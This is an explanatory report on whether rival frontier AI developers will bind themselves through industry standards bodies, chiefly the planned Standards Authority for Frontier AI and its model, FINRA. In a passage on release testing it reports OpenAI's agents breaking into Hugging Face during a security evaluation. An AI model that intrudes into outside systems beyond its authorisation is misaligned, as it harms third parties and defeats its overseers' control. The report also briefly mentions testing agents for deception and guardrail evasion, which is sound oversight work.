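# Will rival AI developers limit their own products through standards bodies they founded?

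## What is an industry-led standards body, and which have frontier AI developers founded?

An industry-led standards body is an organisation through which companies, rather than a government, write common rules for their field. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have founded or joined several since 2020. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another, this time for safety, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Any such body starts with a conflict of interest, because the engineers who best understand how a frontier model can fail mostly work for the company that sells it, and a strict safety rule could hold back that company's next product. Outsiders don't have this conflict, but they know less about the technology. It is an open question whether the founders of a shared body will adopt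 rules that can delay, restrict or stop their own models.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is an agreed definition or requirement that many parties can follow, such as the voltage of a wall socket or the impact that the foam in a bicycle helmet must absorb. *Coffee & Standards* (Rudin, 2026), a guide by a Microsoft lawyer writing in his own name, distinguishes standards for measurement and construction, health and safety, management processes, and interoperability. Interoperability standards fix the interface between two products, such as the format in which one program passes data to another, but not how each product works internally. Management standards require a company to have a process and to be able to describe it. In Rudin's analogy, a firm that must move goods from one mountain top to another may hike, build a bridge or fly a helicopter, as long as it has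 a plan that someone else can evaluate.

Most interoperability standards are voluntary. A company can vote for a specification and never implement it, and companies that dislike the direction of the work can continue it elsewhere. Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed their own group in 2004 to develop HTML, the language of web pages, while the World Wide Web Consortium pursued a different successor. Rudin therefore advises practitioners to build agreement during drafting, since a majority that outvotes the companies whose adoption it needs may end up with a standard that no one uses.

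Standards bodies differ in who votes, who pays and who must comply. In a consortium, companies set up and fund the body and choose its membership and voting rules. The simplest consortium is a contract that every participant signs. Rudin puts its practical limit at eight to twelve companies. Changing the contract generally requires everyone to sign again, so each participant has something close to a veto. Larger consortia incorporate, hire staff and sort their members into tiers, and the top tier typically sets the direction, approves specifications and manages the budget. The Joint Development Foundation provides a ready-made legal structure for standards work. In its projects, working groups write the drafts and a steering committee approves the final text, according to its *Introduction to Standards for OSS Projects*. Members of a consortium normally decide whether to follow the standards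 it produces.

An accredited standards developer is an organization whose process for making rules has been approved by an outside authority. In the United States that authority is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which writes no standards itself. Rudin lists the conditions as openness, a balance of interests, decisions by consensus, a right of appeal and transparency. They are meant to keep a few dominant companies from writing a standard to suit themselves, by giving customers and other affected groups a say along with producers. Accreditation does not cover funding, which commonly comes from membership dues and the sale of documents. The standards are voluntary, so a company that loses the argument in an accredited committee can ignore the outcome as freely as it could in a consortium.

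A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that sets compulsory rules for its own industry and enforces them on members, often under a government agency. Members fund it through fees, and their representatives usually share its board with people from outside the industry. Its power depends on what a member loses by leaving, and if members can resign without loss, it is in practice a consortium. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for SAFA, regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a firm that deals with the public generally must belong to it to stay in business.

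Governments can also make a voluntary standard binding, and *Appendix A* of Rudin's guide describes two ways. A US agency can cite a private standard in a regulation, which makes it a legal requirement. In the European Union, a company is presumed to comply with a law if it meets the relevant "harmonised" standard, which is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the Official Journal. Rudin observes that the EU's AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which gives the people who write them a good deal of quiet influence. When a government's purchasing policy cites an international standard, he writes, Microsoft can help to write that standard "to make sure it reflects our practices". This is harmless and probably useful for a data format, but it is a reason for caution with safety standards, because a rule that describes what its writers already do will not restrain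 them, even once it has the force of law.

### Four kinds of rule

The type of body settles who has to obey, but obedience may cost a great deal or nothing at all, depending on the rule.

Developers give up the least when they adopt interoperability rules. The leading AI example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. By December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which now hosts the protocol, counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers, the programs that make a tool or data source available to a model. By then, Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had voluntarily adopted MCP in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot because it made their own products more useful.

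A disclosure rule obliges a company to publish or report something. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page contains one, which requires member firms to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Critics, customers and courts can then hold a firm to what it published. But a firm can meet the requirement with lax guidelines, and the requirement does not stop it from selling the model.

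Companies that share a testing method measure models the same way, so one developer's results can be compared with another's. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 17 June 2026, is writing testing criteria and evaluation guidelines that turn broad international standards into points an assessor can check. A supplier that has shown that its component conforms can pass the evidence to the firms that build on it, so they do not need to repeat the work. A developer with poor results might lose some buyers, but a shared method does not by itself set a minimum score that a model must reach before it can go on the market.

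A safety constraint is a rule that can delay, restrict or stop the training, internal use or release of a member's own model. A recent example is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. An industry body could write a milder rule that bars members from releasing a model that fails a named test until an outside assessor confirms the fix.

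Only a safety constraint tests whether rivals will limit themselves. A founder can comply with every interoperability, disclosure and testing rule described above and still release each model on the day it had planned. Success with such rules is good evidence that competitors can cooperate when it is easy or profitable, but rather poor evidence of what they will do when one of them stands to lose a launch. Supporters of industry bodies reasonably reply that nobody can enforce a pass mark before there is an agreed test and a duty to report the results. These rules are therefore useful groundwork, but a constraint exists only when the body sets a threshold and someone other than the developer decides whether the model has met it.

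The Frontier Model Forum also requires evidence that a member reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". This goes further than disclosure, because each member must have a process that could stop a release. In Rudin's terms it is a management standard, since each member decides when to use that process. A company could satisfy the wording even if its reviews had always ended in approval.

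Strict safety rules are not always bad for business. Rudin gives the example of American carmakers that push for worldwide adoption of European bumper standards, because local manufacturers that only have to meet weaker national rules can sell cheaper cars. A limit that binds every competitor harms each company less than a limit it accepts alone. The conflict of interest is real, but it does not determine what a shared body will do.

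### The bodies and their founders

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest body that frontier developers set up for themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement that Google published under the same title, dates the launch to 26 July 2023 and commits the four founders to safety research, identifying best practices and sharing information with governments and others. It limits membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. Amazon and Meta have since joined, according to the Forum's list of members. Each member must help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years, so the companies under the rules also pay for the body.

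The Agentic AI Foundation has a different purpose and a much wider membership. It works on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, and is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source software projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent framework called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a particular project. OpenAI's launch statement, which the Agentic AI Foundation carries on its site, names those three companies as co-founders and lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare as supporters. All eight are members at the top tier, "Platinum", and each placed one representative on the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee. The Agentic AI Foundation had more than 300 members by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation,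 2026). One would expect an interoperability body to grow this way, since every new participant makes the shared protocol more valuable to the others, whereas a body that could block releases would not offer that incentive to join.

Appia began with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, industrial firms such as Siemens and Ericsson, the testing company Nemko, and the AI insurer Armilla AI. The Linux Foundation's list of members did not include Anthropic. Membership gives some influence to customers, assessors and an insurer, who want test results they can rely on. But Appia has little power over its members. In an FAQ on a mirror of its website, the Appia Foundation says that conformity with its specifications is a technical result without legal status, and that it has no regulatory authority.

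Frontier developers also belong to three bodies with a broader membership. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attack. MLCommons runs shared benchmarks, which at first measured the speed of AI hardware and software and later also covered safety. In 2023, the Forum's founders named it among the existing efforts they hoped to support. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a format for signed records that show where an image, video or other file came from and whether AI was used to make it. Google and OpenAI joined its steering committee in 2024, three years after other companies founded it.

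| Body | Founders | Date | Main kind of rule | Must members comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Disclosure and internal safety review | Yes, with the entry criteria; each member makes its own release decisions |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Anthropic, Block, OpenAI | December 2025 | Interoperability | No; adoption is voluntary |
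| Coalition for Secure AI | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others | July 2024 | Shared security methods | No; it issues guidance |
| MLCommons | Google, Nvidia, Intel, Facebook (now Meta) and others | December 2020 | Shared testing method | Only when they submit results to a benchmark |
| C2PA | Adobe, Arm, BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic | February 2021 | Disclosure, through an interoperable format | Only for products that claim conformity |
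| Appia Foundation | 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | June 2026 | Shared testing method | No; firms use the specifications to demonstrate conformity |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Testing, incident reporting and certification of auditors | Undecided as of September 2026 |

The evidence for SAFA is thinner than for the other six. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The name, the timetable and the absence of government oversight come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeated that account without independent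 confirmation and added, from later reports, that SAFA would write rules on how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how independent auditors earn certification. These testing and disclosure rules would amount to a safety constraint only if a failed test or a bad audit could hold up a founder's model, and the companies had not yet said what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

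## What would the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI do, and how does its model, FINRA, work?

SAFA began as a proposal by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He wanted a body under federal oversight that could eventually keep a dangerous model off the US market. By September 2026, the three founders had dropped federal oversight from the plan. Both versions took FINRA as their model. FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or put it out of business because federal law requires such firms to belong to it, but SAFA would have no such law.

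### The proposal of July 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis argued that AI developers are in a commercial and geopolitical race and that their models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. He therefore asked the United States to set up a standards body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire scarce experts and pay for large-scale computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run.

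He was more specific about who would control the body in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), alongside members from industry, government and open-source AI. The body would answer to the US government, and he hoped it would be running before the end of the year.

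The Authority would first decide which models to cover. It would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold on them. A model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The Authority would keep raising or replacing the benchmarks as models improved. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but would exempt those below the threshold, including most work by startups and universities. Hassabis wanted to include open models because, he told Axios, models that anyone can download might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, and no government could then recall them.

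A threshold based on capability can cover a dangerous model that was cheap to build, which one based on cost or computing power could miss. It also gives whoever picks the benchmarks a say in which companies bear the burden. Hassabis expects developers to want the designation for its prestige. That is plausible for a small laboratory that needs to impress customers, but a company with a billion users has little need for that prestige.

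The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security is involved. For AI agents, the body could look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the developers when designing them, and later it would write "held-out" tests that developers never see in advance, so that no one could train a model to pass them.

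In the first stage, Frontier Labs would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". The wording matters, because it sets a maximum. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, a commentary in Fortune, describes the period as at least 30 days, which would guarantee the testers a month. Under Hassabis's own phrase, a developer that handed over its model two days before launch would still have taken part. Companies had already bargained over the length of such a review that spring. A draft presidential order would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release, and technology companies pushed for 14, according to an AFP report in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

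In the second stage, a frontier model would have to pass the assessment before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This would be a full safety constraint, since someone other than the developer could block a release. Hassabis writes that a formal requirement "could quickly follow" if the assessment is "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide this or by when. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the AI safety organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but asked for a clear and precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

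Bengio's worry is serious because the condition may be hard to meet for purely scientific reasons. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks become useless once models reach the top scores, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that its developer has since changed. A founder that preferred the voluntary stage could truthfully cite these problems for years.

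A release test also does not cover what happens earlier in development. In July, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and code. A review in the last month before a public launch would have come too late to prevent that. Hassabis does include one measure that would apply earlier, which is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. He gives it half a sentence, and does not say who would call the slowdown, on what evidence, or what would happen to a laboratory that refused. The idea is still notable because it comes from the head of a leading laboratory.

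Many of his competitors liked the plan. Kahn lists the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and the cloud storage company Box among its supporters, and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, who often opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead whatever the harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already asked for something stronger, a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. The endorsements are weak evidence of how the same people would vote on a pass mark, because the plan's first stage bound nobody.

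### How the federal oversight fell away

The Trump administration had already abandoned one attempt at pre-release testing in May 2026, when the president declined to sign the order that would have offered the government up to 90 days of access. The draft expressly ruled out licensing, but Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review could one day become mandatory. Two months later, Hassabis openly proposed moving from voluntary to mandatory review. The Washington Post attributed the president's change of mind to calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Gulf News also reports that Musk called the claim false and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the order was abandoned.

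OpenAI at first backed a government tester rather than an industry body. Its blueprint of 2 June 2026 called for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint also proposed a federal law that would adopt the main elements of several state AI laws and override the states. CAISI was poorly prepared for a larger role. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked at Anthropic.

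Meanwhile, the government was restricting models case by case. In June it issued export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies protested that the measures were excessive for the risks. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its models, according to Axios, with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". By comparison, even a company that expected to be tested could find a standards body attractive, because its tests and timetable would be known.

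On 17 July, three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) relays the details, all from unnamed sources. The regulator would be independent and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and technology companies that found the government inconsistent.

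The administration then drafted an executive order. Two people who had seen a draft told The Information that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). By 28 August the order had reportedly stalled, according to Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account of the later reporting on SAFA, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The two explanations for the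 delay are compatible, since public opposition from Meta and Nvidia could have made the draft lose support inside the White House, but both rely on anonymous sources.

If that instruction is accurate, the founders asked for a government backstop but lost to companies that wanted no new body at all. That is evidence of good intent, but it doesn't change what SAFA could do. Hassabis's design depended on federal authority for its one hard rule, the requirement to pass before deployment. A private body can ask its members to hold back a failed model, but it can't shut them out of the US market.

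The three companies were already talking before Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Three days later, OpenAI said publicly that the three were working on an idea from Hassabis's proposal.

### What SAFA would do

李 adds a fourth, less discussed task to the reported work on testing, incident reports and certifying auditors. The authority would spell out how each laboratory must carry out the voluntary safety commitments it has already made.

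This last task could matter more than it seems to. A promise to "evaluate models for dangerous capabilities" is almost impossible to break, because any test will satisfy it. If SAFA specified which capabilities to test for, how hard testers must try to draw them out, and when they must test, an outsider could tell whether a company had broken its promise. But SAFA would work from the founders' own promises, so it would add no limit that they had not already accepted in some form.

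SAFA could use its power to certify auditors to keep out firms that approve everything, which would make audits more useful to the public. It could also refuse to certify auditors that the founders found too demanding, and few people outside the industry could tell which it was doing. The effect of its rules on incident reports would depend on whether the reports go to the public, to the government or only to the other members.

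The companies had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. CAISI already evaluates frontier models for the federal government, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt it has the expertise and funding to keep up. Some members of the working group wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests, but the group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Running its own tests would give SAFA independent knowledge of its members' models, so it would not have to rely on results from CAISI, contractors or the developers.

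Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment, as in Hassabis's plan, but the working group did not expect the first round to include Meta or most open-source developers. Their models could come under the standards later if they crossed the threshold. This is a considerable retreat from the July proposal, which covered every frontier-class model sold in the United States. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products. As long as Meta can stay outside, any rule that delays releases will slow the three founders but not Meta. People in the industry also fear that the standards will become a barrier to newcomers, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

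According to the unnamed sources, people considered for SAFA's chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job and contacted Prabhakar. 李 cautions that the companies had not yet approached everyone named, and that some might no longer be under consideration.

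The people suggested for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Christiano advises CAISI. Both know a lot about how models fail. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so his appointment would put a director of one founder's affiliate in a post that should be independent of all three founders. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because the field is small.

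None of these accounts mentions sanctions. A contract among the members could include penalties such as fines, publication of failed audits, or suspension, but the founders would have to agree to them in advance and could leave if they changed their minds. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve the underlying problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern.

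As far as the public record shows, SAFA was still a plan in early December 2026. A news aggregator claimed in early October that it had formally launched, but no company announcement or report by an established outlet appears to support this. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the name, timetable, four tasks and candidates still come only from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have separately accepted some related duties under a White House accord, including a promise to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

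Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and said he would devote more time to policy. The plan may benefit from his attention, but he no longer decides when Google releases a model.

### How FINRA makes firms comply

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation with more than 3,000 member firms. Its power over them starts with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join a registered securities association. FINRA is the only such association open to brokerage firms in general. To join, a firm must show that it has enough capital and competent supervisors, and its brokers must pass qualifying examinations.

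FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. After its board approves a proposal, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with the Exchange Act. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Member firms help draft rules through committees and lobby hard, but they can't put a lenient rule into force by outvoting everyone else.

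Examiners then check whether firms follow the rules. They visit on a schedule based on the risk each firm poses, and they open further inquiries after a customer complaint or a suspicious pattern of trades. Firms and their brokers must hand over records and give testimony when FINRA asks. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry for that reason alone.

Most cases end in a settlement. In the others, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, normally a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion generally ends a firm's business with the public.

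FINRA's power to expel firms also depends on the government. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a preliminary ruling of November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private organisation would be exercising government power without government supervision. SEC oversight protects the public, but FINRA may also need it to use its strongest sanction lawfully. SAFA would avoid this problem because its members would join by contract, but for the same reason an expelled member could keep selling its models.

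FINRA mostly polices conduct, and usually after the event, which the AI proposals tend to overlook when they use it as a model. It does review the terms of many public offerings in advance, and brokerage firms cannot proceed with the sale until it states that it has no objection. But that review covers whether the underwriters' pay is fair, not whether the investment is a good one. A body that tested every frontier model for danger and blocked those that failed would be more like a drug regulator. FINRA's record can show whether an industry-funded body will discipline its members, but it provides little evidence about whether such a body would stop a product that its members had spent billions of dollars to develop.

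### What went wrong at the NASD

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD had registered with the SEC in 1939 under a 1938 law. Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let the NASD stop its members from giving outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so firms that stayed out paid more for the same securities. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Hassabis's plan would also start as voluntary and become mandatory. That change took the brokerage industry 44 years, with a commercial penalty for outsiders from the start.

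In 1971 the NASD opened the Nasdaq stock market, and for decades it both owned the market and regulated the firms that traded on it. The most important of these firms were dealers, also called market makers. A dealer offers to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a higher one, and keeps the difference, called the spread. At the time, dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. With many dealers competing for the same orders, one would expect some to narrow the spread to one eighth, or 12.5 cents, and all eight fractions to appear in their quotes.

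Finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz checked this for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. They reported in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that for 70 of them, including Apple, the dealers almost never used an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). If every price is an even eighth, the smallest spread is two eighths, or 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the dealers' selling price and sold them again at their buying price would lose $250 to the spread, compared with $125 if the spread were one eighth. Trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, and the professors raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

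Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz showed that on 27 May dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began to use odd eighths, and the average spread in those stocks fell by nearly half. The dealers denied any collusion, and some economists offered innocent explanations. One was that brokers routinely sent orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price, which left other dealers little reason to compete on their quotes. This may well have helped to keep spreads wide, but it doesn't explain why they narrowed on the day the story appeared in the press, when the dealers' costs and arrangements with brokers hadn't changed since the day before.

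In August 1996, the SEC reported that many dealers had followed a pricing convention that kept odd eighths out of their quotes, and that some had pressured competitors who broke it. The NASD had seen signs of the practice years earlier and had not properly investigated. It had also been lax in enforcing other rules against market makers, such as the duty to trade at the prices they quoted. The SEC blamed these failures on the dealers' undue influence over the NASD's committees, disciplinary process and priorities, and formally censured the organisation.

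As part of the reforms, the NASD agreed to give people from outside the securities industry at least half of its board seats, put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary cases, and spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It had already begun to move its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary, and it later sold Nasdaq. The SEC separately required dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than the dealers' own quotes, so that the public could compete with dealers directly. More than thirty dealers paid about $1 billion in total to settle a lawsuit by investors.

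The NASD's rules already required dealers to treat customers fairly, but the dealers could get around them because the staff did not ask awkward questions of the firms that dominated the organisation. The same could happen at SAFA, however good its written standards are, and outsiders could find it harder to detect. Christie and Schultz could catch the dealers because the quotes were available to researchers. The results of safety tests on an unreleased model normally belong to the developer, so outside researchers would have nothing to analyse unless SAFA required its members to publish them.

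The episode also gives some support to self-regulation. The SEC used its existing powers to impose a more independent board and better enforcement on the NASD, rather than abolishing it or taking over its work, and the organisation survived to become FINRA. But this is an argument for self-regulation in which the government can step in, and nobody would hold the same powers over SAFA.

### FINRA's record today

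The reforms have not ended the complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the firms that fund it rather than the investors it should protect, and whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. Kahn reports that Bennett said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

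In June 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. This was FINRA's largest financial penalty up to then. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue, enough to hurt but far too little to threaten the business. Bennett's criticism is therefore credible for large firms. A small firm that could not afford such a sum, or that faces expulsion, would find FINRA much harder to ignore.

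FINRA gained the power to designate a firm as "restricted" if it poses a high risk to investors, but it designated none in the first year. Using public information on customer complaints, regulatory actions and the number of brokers who had come from expelled firms, SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 brokerages that in its view deserved the designation. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it works in a business that benefits when brokers look bad. But it used public data, and the gap between 13 firms and none is large.

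A partial answer is that a bad record doesn't automatically earn a firm the label. FINRA first compares the firm's record with those of firms of a similar size, then reviews the ones that stand out. A firm identified for the first time gets one chance to reduce its staff to fall below the threshold. It can also argue that it doesn't need the restrictions, which may include putting money in an account it can't draw on without FINRA's consent. Some of SLCG's 13 may have avoided the label in one of these ways, and if a firm did so by dismissing its worst brokers, the rule worked. But only the final designations are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule deterred bad firms or FINRA was too lenient with them.

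FINRA's main structural defence against capture is that public members of its board must outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues consider this useful but incomplete, because public members may develop their own conflicts of interest over time. They compare a testing body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. They propose letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but using only neutral money to fund the work of defining "safe". They would also tie each company's funding to several years of guaranteed access to its models, including those it uses internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw its money or its access.

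An AI standards body would start out furthest behind FINRA in access. FINRA's examiners can demand a firm's records, while outside testers today generally need a developer's permission to see a model, and they get it under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An AI tester would also have to protect what it learned, because a thorough test of a frontier model could produce instructions for a cyberattack. No FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national-security secret.

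The table below compares FINRA's powers with those reported for SAFA up to early December 2026. Everything in the last column comes from unnamed sources, except the FINRA model and the three companies' involvement.

| Power | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compel firms to join | Yes; federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong | None reported; membership terms undecided |
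| Write rules | Yes, subject to SEC approval | Yes, on testing, incident reports and auditors; no government approval |
| Decide who falls under the rules | Mostly a matter for Congress and the SEC | Yes; it would set the thresholds for frontier models |
| Examine members | Yes; it can demand records and testimony | Undecided whether it would test models itself; no right of access reported |
| Require incident reports | Yes | It would write the reporting rules; unclear whether they would bind members |
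| Certify auditors | No; a separate body oversees the auditors of brokerage firms | Yes |
| Fine members | Yes | Not set out |
| Expel members | Yes, subject to SEC review; the firm must generally stop dealing with the public | Not set out; an expelled developer could still sell its models |
| Block a product before release | Only in narrow cases, such as unfair underwriting terms | Not reported; part of Hassabis's July proposal |
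| Coordinate an industry slowdown | No | Not reported; part of Hassabis's July proposal |
| Government backstop | The SEC, which can change its rules and overturn its penalties | None |

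## When does it pay rival companies to limit their own products?

No law would require developers to join SAFA or stay in it, so its founders would follow a strict rule only while they expected this to serve them better than breaking it or leaving. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, using simple games to work out when rivals can rely on each other's restraint, and models of professions and trade bodies to work out how strict a rule members are likely to write for themselves. Most of this work concerns professions, brokers and polluting factories, and some of its assumptions fit frontier AI badly.

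### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model almost ready. Each can restrain itself by holding the model back until it passes an agreed safety test, or race by releasing it immediately. Neither knows what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company, counting profit, market position and anything else its managers care about. The numbers are illustrative.

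| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Game theorists label these payoffs R (8) when both companies hold back, P (4) when both race, T (10) for a company that races alone, and S (1) for one that holds back while its rival races.

If company B holds back, its rival A gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each, when they would have gotten 8 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because a company that believed its rival's promise would still gain by racing.

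More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described much the same trap in a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" and urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. Their account deserves some weight because they work under that pressure. But most of them don't set release dates, and a company that simply wanted to race could offer the same explanation.

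The game changes if each company would rather restrain together than race alone. This happens if T falls from 10 to 7, perhaps because the managers expect a hasty release to end badly, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, by 4 to 1, but restraint is now the better reply to a rival that restrains, by 8 to 7. This is an assurance game, which can settle with both companies restrained or both racing, depending on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, restraint is a company's best choice only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to restrain. At exactly 75%, restraint and racing are both worth 6.25 on average.

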